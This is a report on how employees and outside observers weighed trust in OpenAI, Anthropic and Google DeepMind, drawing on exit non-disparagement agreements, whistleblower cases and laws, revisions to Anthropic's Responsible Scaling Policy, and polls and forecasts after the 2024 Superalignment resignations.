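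### Who was still bound, and who had nothing to say

OpenAI announced on 22 May that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It would also release former employees from existing clauses, unless both sides had promised not to disparage each other. In some emails to them, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement. At least one person who had worked there before 2019 learned that the company was lifting only the non-disparagement clause and a ban on soliciting its staff or customers. An employee from that period realised that announcing the release would reveal an agreement that was still supposed to be secret, and asked the company for permission first.

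*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to list the former employees who were still bound. It identified more than 500 who might have signed, only five of whom had publicly reported being released. It expressed particular concern about people who had gone on to work in AI policy or safety testing, because someone who has secretly promised not to criticise OpenAI is poorly placed to evaluate it. It invited anyone free of the agreement to say so, which would make the others' silence more conspicuous. The idea came from "warrant canaries", notices that a company has never received a secret government demand for customer data, which the company removes if it receives one.

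The list included people who had never signed. Geoffrey Irving, research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, was one of several who asked for a correction. Piper wrote in the discussion that about half a dozen people she had spoken to before the releases had told her they had now been released. She knew of nobody who signed after 2019 and didn't get an email, except people with mutual agreements, such as Sutskever. Former employees from before 2019 didn't always get an email but could get a release by asking.

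Piper could have missed someone, but people still bound could contact her anonymously, and a selective release would have been hard to keep secret. OpenAI probably released most people. Sutskever's mutual agreement is another reason to give little weight to the warm statement he made when he left.

Many of those on the list may not have wanted to criticise OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, the former alignment researcher, had signed an agreement and still had a financial interest in the company. He thought it had been highly inappropriate for OpenAI to issue the agreements so widely, but he doubted they had constrained everyone. He wrote that some people might not have noticed the clause, and that most were not inclined to attack a former employer or join a public controversy. People in policy jobs also have a professional reason to avoid criticising individual companies.

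Barnes did not recall the risk of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to suppress criticism, because they cover anything a person has learned inside a lab. In her view, the non-disparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. She also mentioned the labs' informal power to collaborate less with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. And many researchers want people to see them as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

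If Hilton and Barnes are right, the exit agreement hid less than its terms suggest, but silence would have been weak evidence of good conduct even without it. Suppose 70% of departing staff would stay quiet about bad conduct for ordinary reasons. Three silent departures would then raise an outsider's confidence that the lab is behaving well from 50% to 68%. The agreement lowers that figure to 54%, a loss of 14 points instead of 42.

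Events after the releases give some support to this view. Piper said the overwhelming majority of people who received an email made no immediate public comment. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees signed the open letter in June 2024, and twelve former employees asked to join Musk's case the following April, out of a pool of more than 500. But the releases left ordinary confidentiality in place, so some who stayed silent may have had criticisms they couldn't explain without revealing secrets.

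### The Right to Warn letter

The June letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was mainly about the obligations that remained. Two people from Google DeepMind signed it along with the eleven from OpenAI. The signers argued that AI companies knew far more than the public about their systems' risks and the adequacy of their safeguards, and had little duty to share it. Employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, they wrote, but confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

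The signers asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. They wanted an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and a culture in which employees could criticise openly as long as they protected trade secrets. Their most demanding request was that companies not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Employees would have to use an adequate anonymous process first if one existed, but otherwise they should be free to go to the public.

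A company could reasonably object that this would let each employee decide when the internal routes had failed. Confidentiality also protects information the signers would not want published, such as details that would help someone steal a model. The letter would let companies protect trade secrets, but it doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over whether a disclosure was justified.

Platformer criticised the letter for giving few details and for saying little about what safe development would look like. It expected readers to interpret the letter according to their existing views on AI safety. The lack of detail is weak evidence that there was little to report, because the signers were complaining about agreements that stopped them from saying more. Saunders's testimony three months later was more specific.

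### Legal protection since 2024

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named whistleblower protections among the key ways to make AI companies more transparent. California then passed SB 53, which includes such protections and took effect in January 2026.

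SB 53 protects employees' safety disclosures only if they concern a catastrophic danger, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments had also narrowed who was eligible for protection. A Superalignment member who wanted to report that managers kept refusing the team's requests for compute would have struggled to show a danger on that scale.

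No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies, and most states protect only reports of illegal acts. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would also stop companies from making employees agree in advance to settle disputes in private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors as well. Congress had not passed either version by August 2026.

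The federal standard would suit Saunders's security complaint better than California's would, since the theft of a leading AI model could threaten national security even if no one could predict 50 deaths. The federal standard would be less useful for a gradual loss of trust in managers, which is hard to describe as a specific danger. Employees could also use it to warn the government without the public finding out, so insiders and outsiders might still disagree for years.

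Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, an early employee of Musk's AI company xAI, sued in June 2026 over his dismissal, which came before SB 53 took effect. He says co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. He argues in the lawsuit that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law. That wording fits the usual legal requirement that whistleblowers report lawbreaking, even if Kim's main concern was danger. xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

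Even under a law with a broader definition of danger, retaliation would still be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. Coworkers who don't know which account is true may still decide it is safer to say nothing.

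### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at what happened to whistleblowers in other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. They spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 items of information from interviews, news reports and academic work. They gave ranges where some cases lacked information.

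| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| First reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing | At least 67% |
| First reported to someone inside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their final report to an outside party | At least 83% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Also had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
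| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Benefited in their career | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Aschenbrenner described a similar move from internal to external reporting. He wrote a memo for colleagues, then spoke on a podcast after OpenAI had dismissed him. Whistleblowers can have mixed motives, including grudges, and still be right. More than half of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation, including the loss of their jobs in at least 20% of cases, so OpenAI's former employees had reason to fear retaliation as well as the terms of their exit agreements.

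These percentages are not good estimates of what would happen to a typical AI employee. The sample is small, and it consists of famous cases, which probably explains why so few of the whistleblowers were anonymous. Retaliation may also have helped make some of the cases famous, in which case the study would overstate how common retaliation is.

Beri and Baker also acknowledge that they included only people whose reports succeeded. They tried to compensate by noting what colleagues who stayed quiet had done, but the information was too sparse to publish. Their study therefore can't show how often people who have seen bad conduct leave without saying anything, which is the figure that matters most in the silence example.

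## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: where staff reported more trust

Anthropic's staff also saw things that outsiders could not, yet through 2025 most of those who spoke publicly defended the company. Nolan (September 2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic had "largely avoided" the rebukes that departing researchers had aimed at OpenAI. So inside knowledge does not always lower trust, at least not quickly or in public.

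There is much less public evidence about Anthropic than about OpenAI, and even less about Google DeepMind. Neither has had a boardroom crisis like OpenAI's or a trial like Musk v. Altman. Most of the evidence consists of forum arguments, company documents and statements by a few people who left in 2026.

### The founders who left OpenAI

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and was a key figure behind its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. At the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to start Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*, which summarises Keach Hagey's reporting, says he lost trust in parts of OpenAI's leadership in 2017–2018. The fuller account republished by To Vima traces the tension to 2016 and a shared house in San Francisco. Many of its details were new in 2026. If the dates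 are right, some of this took about eight years to become public, longer than any of the facts about OpenAI's board or exit agreements.

Amodei explained his reasons in a June 2026 interview, saying he saw no point in arguing with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026). In a transcript published by CEO Interviews, he added that he trusted some companies besides Anthropic, but that some people "don't do the right thing on their own". By then he ran OpenAI's main competitor and was preparing to take it public, so these statements are weaker evidence than a letter from 2020 would be.

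Outsiders in 2020 could see that Dario Amodei, a senior researcher, had left OpenAI with a group of colleagues. That December, OpenAI announced that the group planned a project with more research and less product development. The departure signaled disagreement but did not reveal distrust, since ambition or hurt feelings could also explain it. According to The Decoder, Amodei had repeatedly felt sidelined, and OpenAI had left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

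Non-disparagement agreements may also have kept Anthropic's founders from criticizing OpenAI. When OpenAI released former staff from such agreements in 2024, it kept those that bound both sides. Jacob Hilton's "strong guess" was that these were mainly with the people who had left to found Anthropic.

### Had Anthropic promised not to push the frontier?

Anthropic released Claude 3, a new family of AI models, in March 2024 and advertised it as better than its competitors' models. This surprised people who thought the company had promised not to advance the frontier of capabilities, including Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and the independent writer Gwern. Gwern had discussed the subject with Amodei in October 2022 and had understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones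 and wait for others to move first.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had a different impression before he joined. He thought the strategy was to think carefully about releases and advance capabilities for the sake of safety research, with no rule against improving on the state of the art. Other employees told a LessWrong writer that holding back might have been the company's general aim a couple of years earlier, but had never been an explicit commitment.

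In this case the outsiders had private evidence, because Amodei had spoken to them directly. What he said had made them trust Anthropic more, but they came to think it had misled them. Employees who had not heard him say it could honestly say they knew of no promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and has criticised Anthropic for years, conceded that the evidence for this promise was largely private and so ambiguous to everyone else.

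Employees also had evidence that critics lacked. They described meetings and internal chat channels where colleagues asked Amodei probing questions and got answers they found compelling. The LessWrong writer replied that a leader skilled at reassuring important people would leave them with the same feeling.

How strongly those meetings support trust in Amodei depends on how well a leader who was not candid would have answered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee is 60% confident that Amodei is candid, and that a candid leader would answer hard questions well 95% of the time. If a leader who was not candid would do so 30% of the time, a good answer raises the employee's confidence to 83%. If such a leader would do so 80% of the time, the employee's confidence rises only to 64%. Employees and critics could therefore agree about what happened in the meetings and still disagree about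 Amodei.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes a change in Anthropic's strategy, from staying near the frontier without accelerating it to regarding a push forward as desirable. Zarkesh joined Anthropic only in October 2024, so the letter is not a first-hand account of what Amodei told people in 2022. But it makes it harder to believe that Moskovitz and Gwern simply imagined the earlier policy.

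### Anthropic's own non-disparagement agreements

In mid-2024, weeks after Kelsey Piper revealed OpenAI's exit terms, Habryka wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they had to keep secret. He said he knew this from private information he could not share, and that he knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened anyone's vested equity.

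Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed much of this. He said the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June because their routine use conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

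Habryka called that last remark a lie, because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people to mention the clause. In a later reply, collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish said that Anthropic did not deny offering confidential agreements, and that everyone could now talk about them. The company would still honour mutual agreements.

Another commenter, who supplied a law firm's standard severance letter, said such clauses are common. Taking back equity that people had already earned was much rarer, so Anthropic's conduct was milder than OpenAI's. But most current employees may never have seen a severance agreement, so outsiders can learn little about this practice from those employees' trust in the company.

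The silence of former Anthropic employees was therefore better evidence of good conduct than the silence of former OpenAI employees, but weaker than it looked. Its strength depends on what share of departing employees had signed non-disparagement agreements, which is unknown. People who receive severance may also be more likely than others to have complaints.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its voluntary framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. Under the RSP's original "if-then" commitments, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL).

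| Version | What it said about holding back |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause scaling or delay deployment if its safety procedures fell behind |
| 2.0, October 2024, and its updates | It might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It dropped the unilateral commitment to pause, and set public goals and regular risk reports instead |
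| 3.1, 2026 | It stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit |

Outsiders had trouble following the earlier changes. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, the level for more dangerous models. A correction to that post noted that Anthropic did discuss the change publicly, in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from its updates page, but few people would have found it there.

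Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn mostly from other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They warned that unless companies explained each change to their policies, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening. Because they scored only written policies, an employee who saw careful work that Anthropic's policy did not mention could reasonably have rated the company higher.

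Staff learned of the biggest change long before the public. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces an exchange in which Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said employees could read early discussion of something like version 3 by January 2025, about 13 months before its release. Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the original policy, but thought the new one was better.

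Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, made the insider's case for it in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had seen the old policy push many teams to cooperate on making Claude harder to trick into helping with weapons, and he doubted they would have achieved this without it. But Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from state-backed hackers by then without a pause that might last years, or security measures with much the same effect. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that its models had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have such serious consequences for the company.

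Anthropic (2026) gave similar reasons publicly. It said its biological tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but did not show that it was high. It also said governments had acted slowly, and cited research that found the highest level of security was "currently not possible".

Critics mostly accepted that the old policy was unworkable, and Habryka called it that himself. But he complained that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was a commitment the company could not back out of. Hubinger had told a critic in 2023 that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". After the revision, he said he had only meant that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic could never move them. Karnofsky said a voluntary pause had never been a core goal, and pointed to escape clauses in his earlier writing. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had been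 consistent, but said other employees had not presented the policy that way.

Thomas conceded much of this. He wrote that many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. His admission is strong evidence because it went against his own interest and his employer's.

Outsiders reacted very differently to the announcement. One commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, wasn't angry about the weaker policy because "that was priced in". McInnis had only expected the change, whereas staff who had followed the drafts already knew about it. A reader of Mowshowitz had believed the commitments and now felt unable to judge whom to trust.

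Mowshowitz promised in April 2026 to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is probably too short to meet his condition, but it is some evidence against the view that Anthropic would never slow down voluntarily.

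### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's staff have left much less evidence of their views. One of the two who signed the Right to Warn letter, Neel Nanda, had also worked at Anthropic. He said he signed to support the principle, not because he had anything to warn about at either company, so his signature should hardly lower anyone's trust in DeepMind.

The main public dispute was about timing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card, which summarises a model's capabilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google had called the March version experimental and said it was keeping its commitments. Anyone could compare the two dates, but staff also knew what testing had taken place before the release. Outsiders needed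 that information to judge whether the testing itself was late or only its publication.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, says DeepMind's founders also made an early sacrifice for safety. He credits Demis Hassabis with turning down higher offers to sell DeepMind to Google, which promised an ethics board and, Yudkowsky says, then broke that promise. Employees could trust Hassabis for this reason and still doubt that he could make Google keep its promises. A LessWrong author who talked to staff at three labs in 2023 had a similar impression of well-meaning leaders and a divided culture.

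### Why Anthropic's staff trusted it more

Anthropic's employees may have had better evidence than outsiders. One way to check is to compare forecasts. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the RSP would one day force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. Mowshowitz reports that the market was near 0% by April 2026, although Anthropic's models had improved quickly. Yudkowsky, who had always called the policy empty, predicted this better without inside access. But some insiders also judged it correctly. Thomas, for example, said he had long considered a unilateral pause unlikely. Outsiders seem to have heard more from insiders who were confident in the policy.

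Money alone can't explain the difference between the companies. Habryka noted that the senior staff who had vouched for the RSP were worth at least tens of millions of dollars, but OpenAI's employees also held valuable equity, and some were willing to give it up to criticise the company. Money also didn't keep Anthropic's staff from saying alarming things. In September 2026, when Anthropic was reportedly weeks from listing its shares, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both were describing the danger of the technology, which someone can fear while trusting the people building it.

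Selection and loyalty are harder to separate. Thomas said Anthropic's talk of not pushing the frontier had helped it recruit people who worried about safety, and Jan Leike and John Schulman chose it after working at OpenAI. Such people probably arrived with more trust than average. Zarkesh did too, believing that Anthropic selects for altruism, but left in 2026 no longer confident that its existence made the world better off. Those doubts grew during three months of conversations with people outside the company. Loyalty may have faded, or the conversations may have supplied new evidence. Telling these explanations apart would require dated records of many employees' beliefs before, during and after their time there.

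Zarkesh also thought that trust could weaken restraint. People who believe Anthropic is the most responsible company have a reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Amodei defends staying at the frontier by arguing that this lets Anthropic raise standards for everyone. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he listed costly steps the company had taken, including support for California's SB 53 and strict limits on biological uses of its models. Outsiders can judge those steps about as well as staff can.

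Anthropic may also have had disputes like OpenAI's but no lawsuit to make them public. The resignations of 2026 offer a limited check on this. In *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, accused them of caring more about beating competitors than about safety. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger better than OpenAI's but were "locked in a race to get there first". In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blamed competition and said the problem was "not about one particular company".

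Neither man's main accusation was that Anthropic's leaders had lied to their board or staff, though both had a large audience and an obvious occasion to say so. That makes a hidden record like OpenAI's somewhat less likely but doesn't rule one out. The two researchers may not have known what executives told the directors, and confidentiality may have limited what they could say.

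## How outside observers reacted in May 2024

Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations on Tuesday 14 May 2024. Leike's explanation and Kelsey Piper's first report on the exit agreements both came out that Friday. For three days, outsiders knew that the leaders of OpenAI's best-known safety team had left but not why. Many guessed in public, and because they did so before knowing the answer, their guesses are good evidence of what they expected.

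Some outsiders guessed well. Arthur Breitman, a software entrepreneur, thought the most likely explanation was a change of priorities that had left the safety teams short of staff and chips. He had low confidence that this was right but was highly confident that it was close to the best guess an outsider could make. In the LessWrong comments on *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, one reader recalled that reports on the November 2023 board crisis had already contained hints that Superalignment was not getting its compute, and edited the comment to link to Leike's thread when it appeared. But another commenter, Linch, had wondered whether OpenAI would "keep going with their compute commitments" without the two leaders, apparently assuming that the company had been keeping them until then.

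People also guessed at what the contracts said. Lukas Gloor, another commenter, thought it "likely (though not certain)" that Sutskever and Leike had signed non-disparagement agreements. None of the early reactions in Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up mentions a threat to take back equity.

Several people drew some comfort from how little the two men had said. John David Pressman, who writes about AI, rated his concern at five or six out of ten and reasoned that Leike would have broken any agreement if a catastrophe were imminent. A Twitter user called Mason thought the resignations were a "nothingburger". Mowshowitz accepted that people who expected OpenAI to destroy humanity soon would probably break an NDA. But he was worried about how the company would handle much more powerful AI at some unknown later date, and people who share that worry have less reason to ruin themselves by breaking an NDA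 now.

Because all of these people chose to post, and Mowshowitz chose whom to quote, their comments show which views existed but not how common each was.

### People who had already given up on OpenAI

The commenter Thane Ruthenis said the resignations had not raised their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and called the departures "good news". Ruthenis thought OpenAI had used Superalignment to look responsible, and that so many departures would make this obvious to everyone else.

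For "a brief moment" in 2023, OpenAI's actions had made Ruthenis tentatively optimistic that the company took alignment seriously. Ruthenis therefore lost trust in OpenAI before May 2024, based on public evidence. The hopeful period makes Ruthenis's account more believable, since someone who only wanted to look prescient would have left it out.

Another LessWrong writer was surprised that people were "updating only now" about OpenAI's irresponsibility. The writer thought they should have updated when ChatGPT created a competitive market for chatbots, which drew in companies that did not care about alignment and left everyone less time to solve it. Someone objected that OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to become so popular, and the reply was that causing a race by accident would still be evidence of "vast irresponsibility".

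The ChatGPT launch was public, but observers drew different conclusions from it. It had raised Nathan Labenz's trust in OpenAI because he was judging the product's safeguards, whereas the LessWrong writer was judging its effect on competitors. People who "updated at ChatGPT" did so partly because of their view of what made OpenAI dangerous.

Some critics had put their complaints in writing long before the resignations. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post from before May 2024, reproduces a letter sent nine months earlier to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation for people who want to do good. The letter objected that the organisation's job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic without warning applicants about OpenAI's risky behaviour, and it blamed OpenAI for pushing Google and others into a race. It criticised what OpenAI did openly and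 did not anticipate the refused compute or the exit agreements.

### People who had heard it from staff

In 2023 a LessWrong writer who posts as Raemon talked to people at several labs while writing an article called *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*. He got the impression from those at OpenAI that there was "really no hope of changing the culture there". He heard at least some desire to be careful from those at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The people he spoke to at all three were generally pessimistic about changing their company's culture and were working instead on standards that might later become regulations.

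Raemon described these conversations in 2024, after the exit agreements had become public, so hindsight may have exaggerated the contrast between the companies. He had also spoken only to staff willing to discuss such things with a safety writer. If his memory is accurate, he knew roughly what Leike would say about OpenAI's culture at least five months before Leike said it.

Raemon wrote that he had formed his earlier impression before it was clear how serious the non-disparagement clauses were and that people had been pressured to sign them. By 2024 he favoured treating OpenAI as "a manipulative adversary by default". He thought there was about a 40% chance that in four years he would think alignment researchers should clearly have stopped working there altogether.

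Outsiders with friends at a lab did not always hear about its worst practices. On the afternoon of 17 May, Soumith Chintala, an AI engineer at Meta, wrote that holding earned equity hostage was "not normal". About four hours later he reported that several former OpenAI employees had confirmed the story to him and had said this was why they never criticised the company. He evidently knew people who could have told him earlier, but they had promised to keep the agreement secret, and he had no particular reason to ask before Piper's report.

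An older LessWrong discussion of how to deal with OpenAI helps explain why more of this did not circulate. One participant, who believed OpenAI was sincerely trying to make the world better, recommended one-to-one meetings instead of public criticism. They argued that public criticism would be ineffective, because people on the forum did not understand the company's plans or incentives, and harmful, because it would make OpenAI's staff defensive. Another participant had once held back too, assuming that well-informed people were quietly deciding what was safe to say. By the time of the discussion, they doubted that any such group existed and wanted a public record that people in different organisations could consult.

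Private meetings could give critics better information and let them persuade staff without embarrassing them. But other outsiders could not read what was said in them. An outsider who spoke to the right employee in 2023 could have lost trust in OpenAI a year earlier than an equally careful outsider who spoke to no employees.

### People who changed their minds

Mowshowitz changed his view of OpenAI a great deal in May 2024, although he had followed the company closely for years. He named the departures that would have worried him most and the news that would have reassured him most: Sutskever back in the office, leading Superalignment, hiring people and getting all the resources he needed. He wrote this after the resignations, so it is not a real forecast, but it suggests that he had still thought the team could recover.

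Mowshowitz thought the two resignations alone would have been ominous, but that people could have attributed them to the aftermath of the board crisis. He was more troubled by the combination of the resignations, the broken compute promise and the exit agreements. He also stopped treating former employees' silence as strong evidence that they had nothing to report. He wrote "It's worse than we knew" on 28 May in a follow-up, *OpenAI: Fallout*, after Piper had published the documents with the executives' signatures.

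Other observers were surprised by how dishonest OpenAI seemed. One LessWrong commenter said that half a year earlier they would have guessed that OpenAI's leaders were misguided but well-meaning. Their view of the company's strategy had not changed, but they now trusted Altman and his circle much less. Another commenter had expected ordinary confidentiality clauses, but not a ban on criticism that also barred former staff from mentioning the ban. This commenter argued that people were reacting to "being systematically deceived", because OpenAI had suppressed the evidence they needed to judge it, and disagreed that they were only now noticing its recklessness.

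The same commenter expected that other labs, especially Anthropic, might have similar agreements. Within weeks, Anthropic confirmed that it had used some, though on milder terms. Few other reactions from that month included a prediction that later evidence even partly confirmed.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, had a more personal reason to feel misled. In 2019 and 2020 he had worked with OpenAI researchers on workshops and a report about how AI companies could show they were behaving responsibly. The report recommended that employees should feel comfortable raising concerns, but in 2019 OpenAI had begun tying its non-disparagement agreements to equity. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that Piper's reporting had left him "shaken", and that he hoped there was an explanation he didn't know about.

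Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was outraged. He was shocked by the way OpenAI had sprung the terms on people who were leaving, but the secrecy did not surprise him, because he believed it was fairly standard for a non-disparagement agreement to forbid people to mention it.

People who did not worry about extinction reacted less strongly. The journalist Timothy Lee said he wasn't upset, since he had never understood what the Superalignment team was doing. But Altman claimed to take the danger seriously, so Lee wanted to know whether Altman had changed his mind about the danger or only about the team. Peter Salib, writing in Lawfare, called the end of the team "very bad news" and addressed readers who doubted that AI could soon threaten humanity's existence. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who expected extreme danger, said the splintering of AI companies' leadership was "not a good sign" but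 still put the chance of AI-driven extinction that decade at about 25%.

### What the public made of it

Most Americans distrusted the industry before any of this came out. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. YouGov conducted the survey for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for government oversight of AI.

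AIPI polled 1,089 registered voters on 18 May 2024, the day after Leike's thread. It showed them videos of GPT-4o, then told them that safety researchers had left, that OpenAI had disbanded the team, and that Leike said the company had put products first. According to AIPI's *Poll*, 47% said these developments made them view OpenAI less favourably, 9% said more favourably, and 44% said the developments made no difference.

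The poll measured how people reacted when a pollster told them the news, and it is weak evidence of how many had already heard it. The summary read to respondents included Leike's complaint, which may have made them feel they ought to react. The 44% who said the news made no difference could have included people who already distrusted OpenAI, people who still trusted it and people who did not care.

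AIPI had asked a similar question after Altman's dismissal and return. In its *New Poll* of 29–30 November 2023, 59% of voters said the turmoil at OpenAI increased the need for regulation. In May 2024, 59% said the same of the departures and the end of the safety team. The events were very different, and one brought much more specific accusations. The identical figures suggest that the question mainly measured how many people already wanted regulation, though margins of error of about four and five points could hide a modest change.

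Two other surveys that summer had similar results. AIPI's *New Poll* of 1–5 June found that 69% of voters would make it illegal for AI companies to retaliate against employees who leaked safety concerns. In the *California Likely Voter Survey*, about two-thirds of respondents did not trust AI developers to focus adequately on safety. Neither survey compares its figure with one from before May, so they cannot show that the disclosures changed anyone's mind.

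Gallup has asked a more consistent question over several years. The share of Americans with "some" or "a lot" of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025 (Bentley-Gallup, 2025), then fell to 27% in May 2026 (Gallup, 2026). If the OpenAI disclosures lowered this trust, the effect was too small or too brief to stop it from rising over the next year. But the question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so trust in OpenAI could have fallen without affecting the result much.

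Many people had no opinion of OpenAI to change. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling company Morning Consult, found that in March and April 2026 44% of American adults either didn't know whether they trusted OpenAI or had no opinion. For Anthropic the figure was 73%. The share of Americans who said they used chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. The disclosures can't have put many people off using chatbots, although people often use products from companies they distrust.

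### What the forecasts measured

The Metaculus forecast that fell to 3% in the week of the resignations is the closest thing to a numerical record of how informed outsiders reacted, but it is a poor measure of trust. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* were estimating the chance of an announcement by 30 June 2027. A company that cared less about accuracy might declare success sooner, so a loss of trust could push the forecast up. Mowshowitz listed the fall among the reactions from before Friday. If that timing is right, forecasters were responding to the resignations alone, because the public had not yet read Leike's explanation or Piper's report.

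The forecast later fell to 1%, where it stood in September 2025 and again in June 2026. By 2026, forecasters would have had reason to lower their estimates just because the deadline was close. Metaculus user NMorrison had opened the question on 5 July 2023, the day OpenAI announced Superalignment.

A question on a second forecasting site, Manifold Markets, was even less useful. *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* closed with the answer "no" on 17 May 2024 because its rules required that answer if the team dissolved, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their opinion of OpenAI.

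A better question would have been whether OpenAI would keep a safety team with real influence. A Twitter user called Tetraspace asked that week how to turn this into a question people could forecast. That would have been hard because outsiders cannot see how often managers listen to a team, even when they can count its members.

### The dispute over 80,000 Hours' job board

Some people also changed what they did. Readers of *OpenAI: Fallout* began posting dated statements that they had signed no agreements they couldn't mention. A more consequential argument began on 3 July, when *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) called on 80,000 Hours to stop sending people to OpenAI.

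In February 2024, 80,000 Hours was still defending its practice of listing even non-safety jobs at leading AI labs, partly on the grounds that the labs were good places to build a career. Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, now replied that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI to prioritise work on existential safety. He said that since the news stories, the board had limited its OpenAI listings to information security jobs and those directly concerned with safety.

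The organisation gave up listings it had recently defended, which is stronger evidence of a change of mind than most of the comments made in May. The letter it received in 2023 had not been enough to make it drop them.

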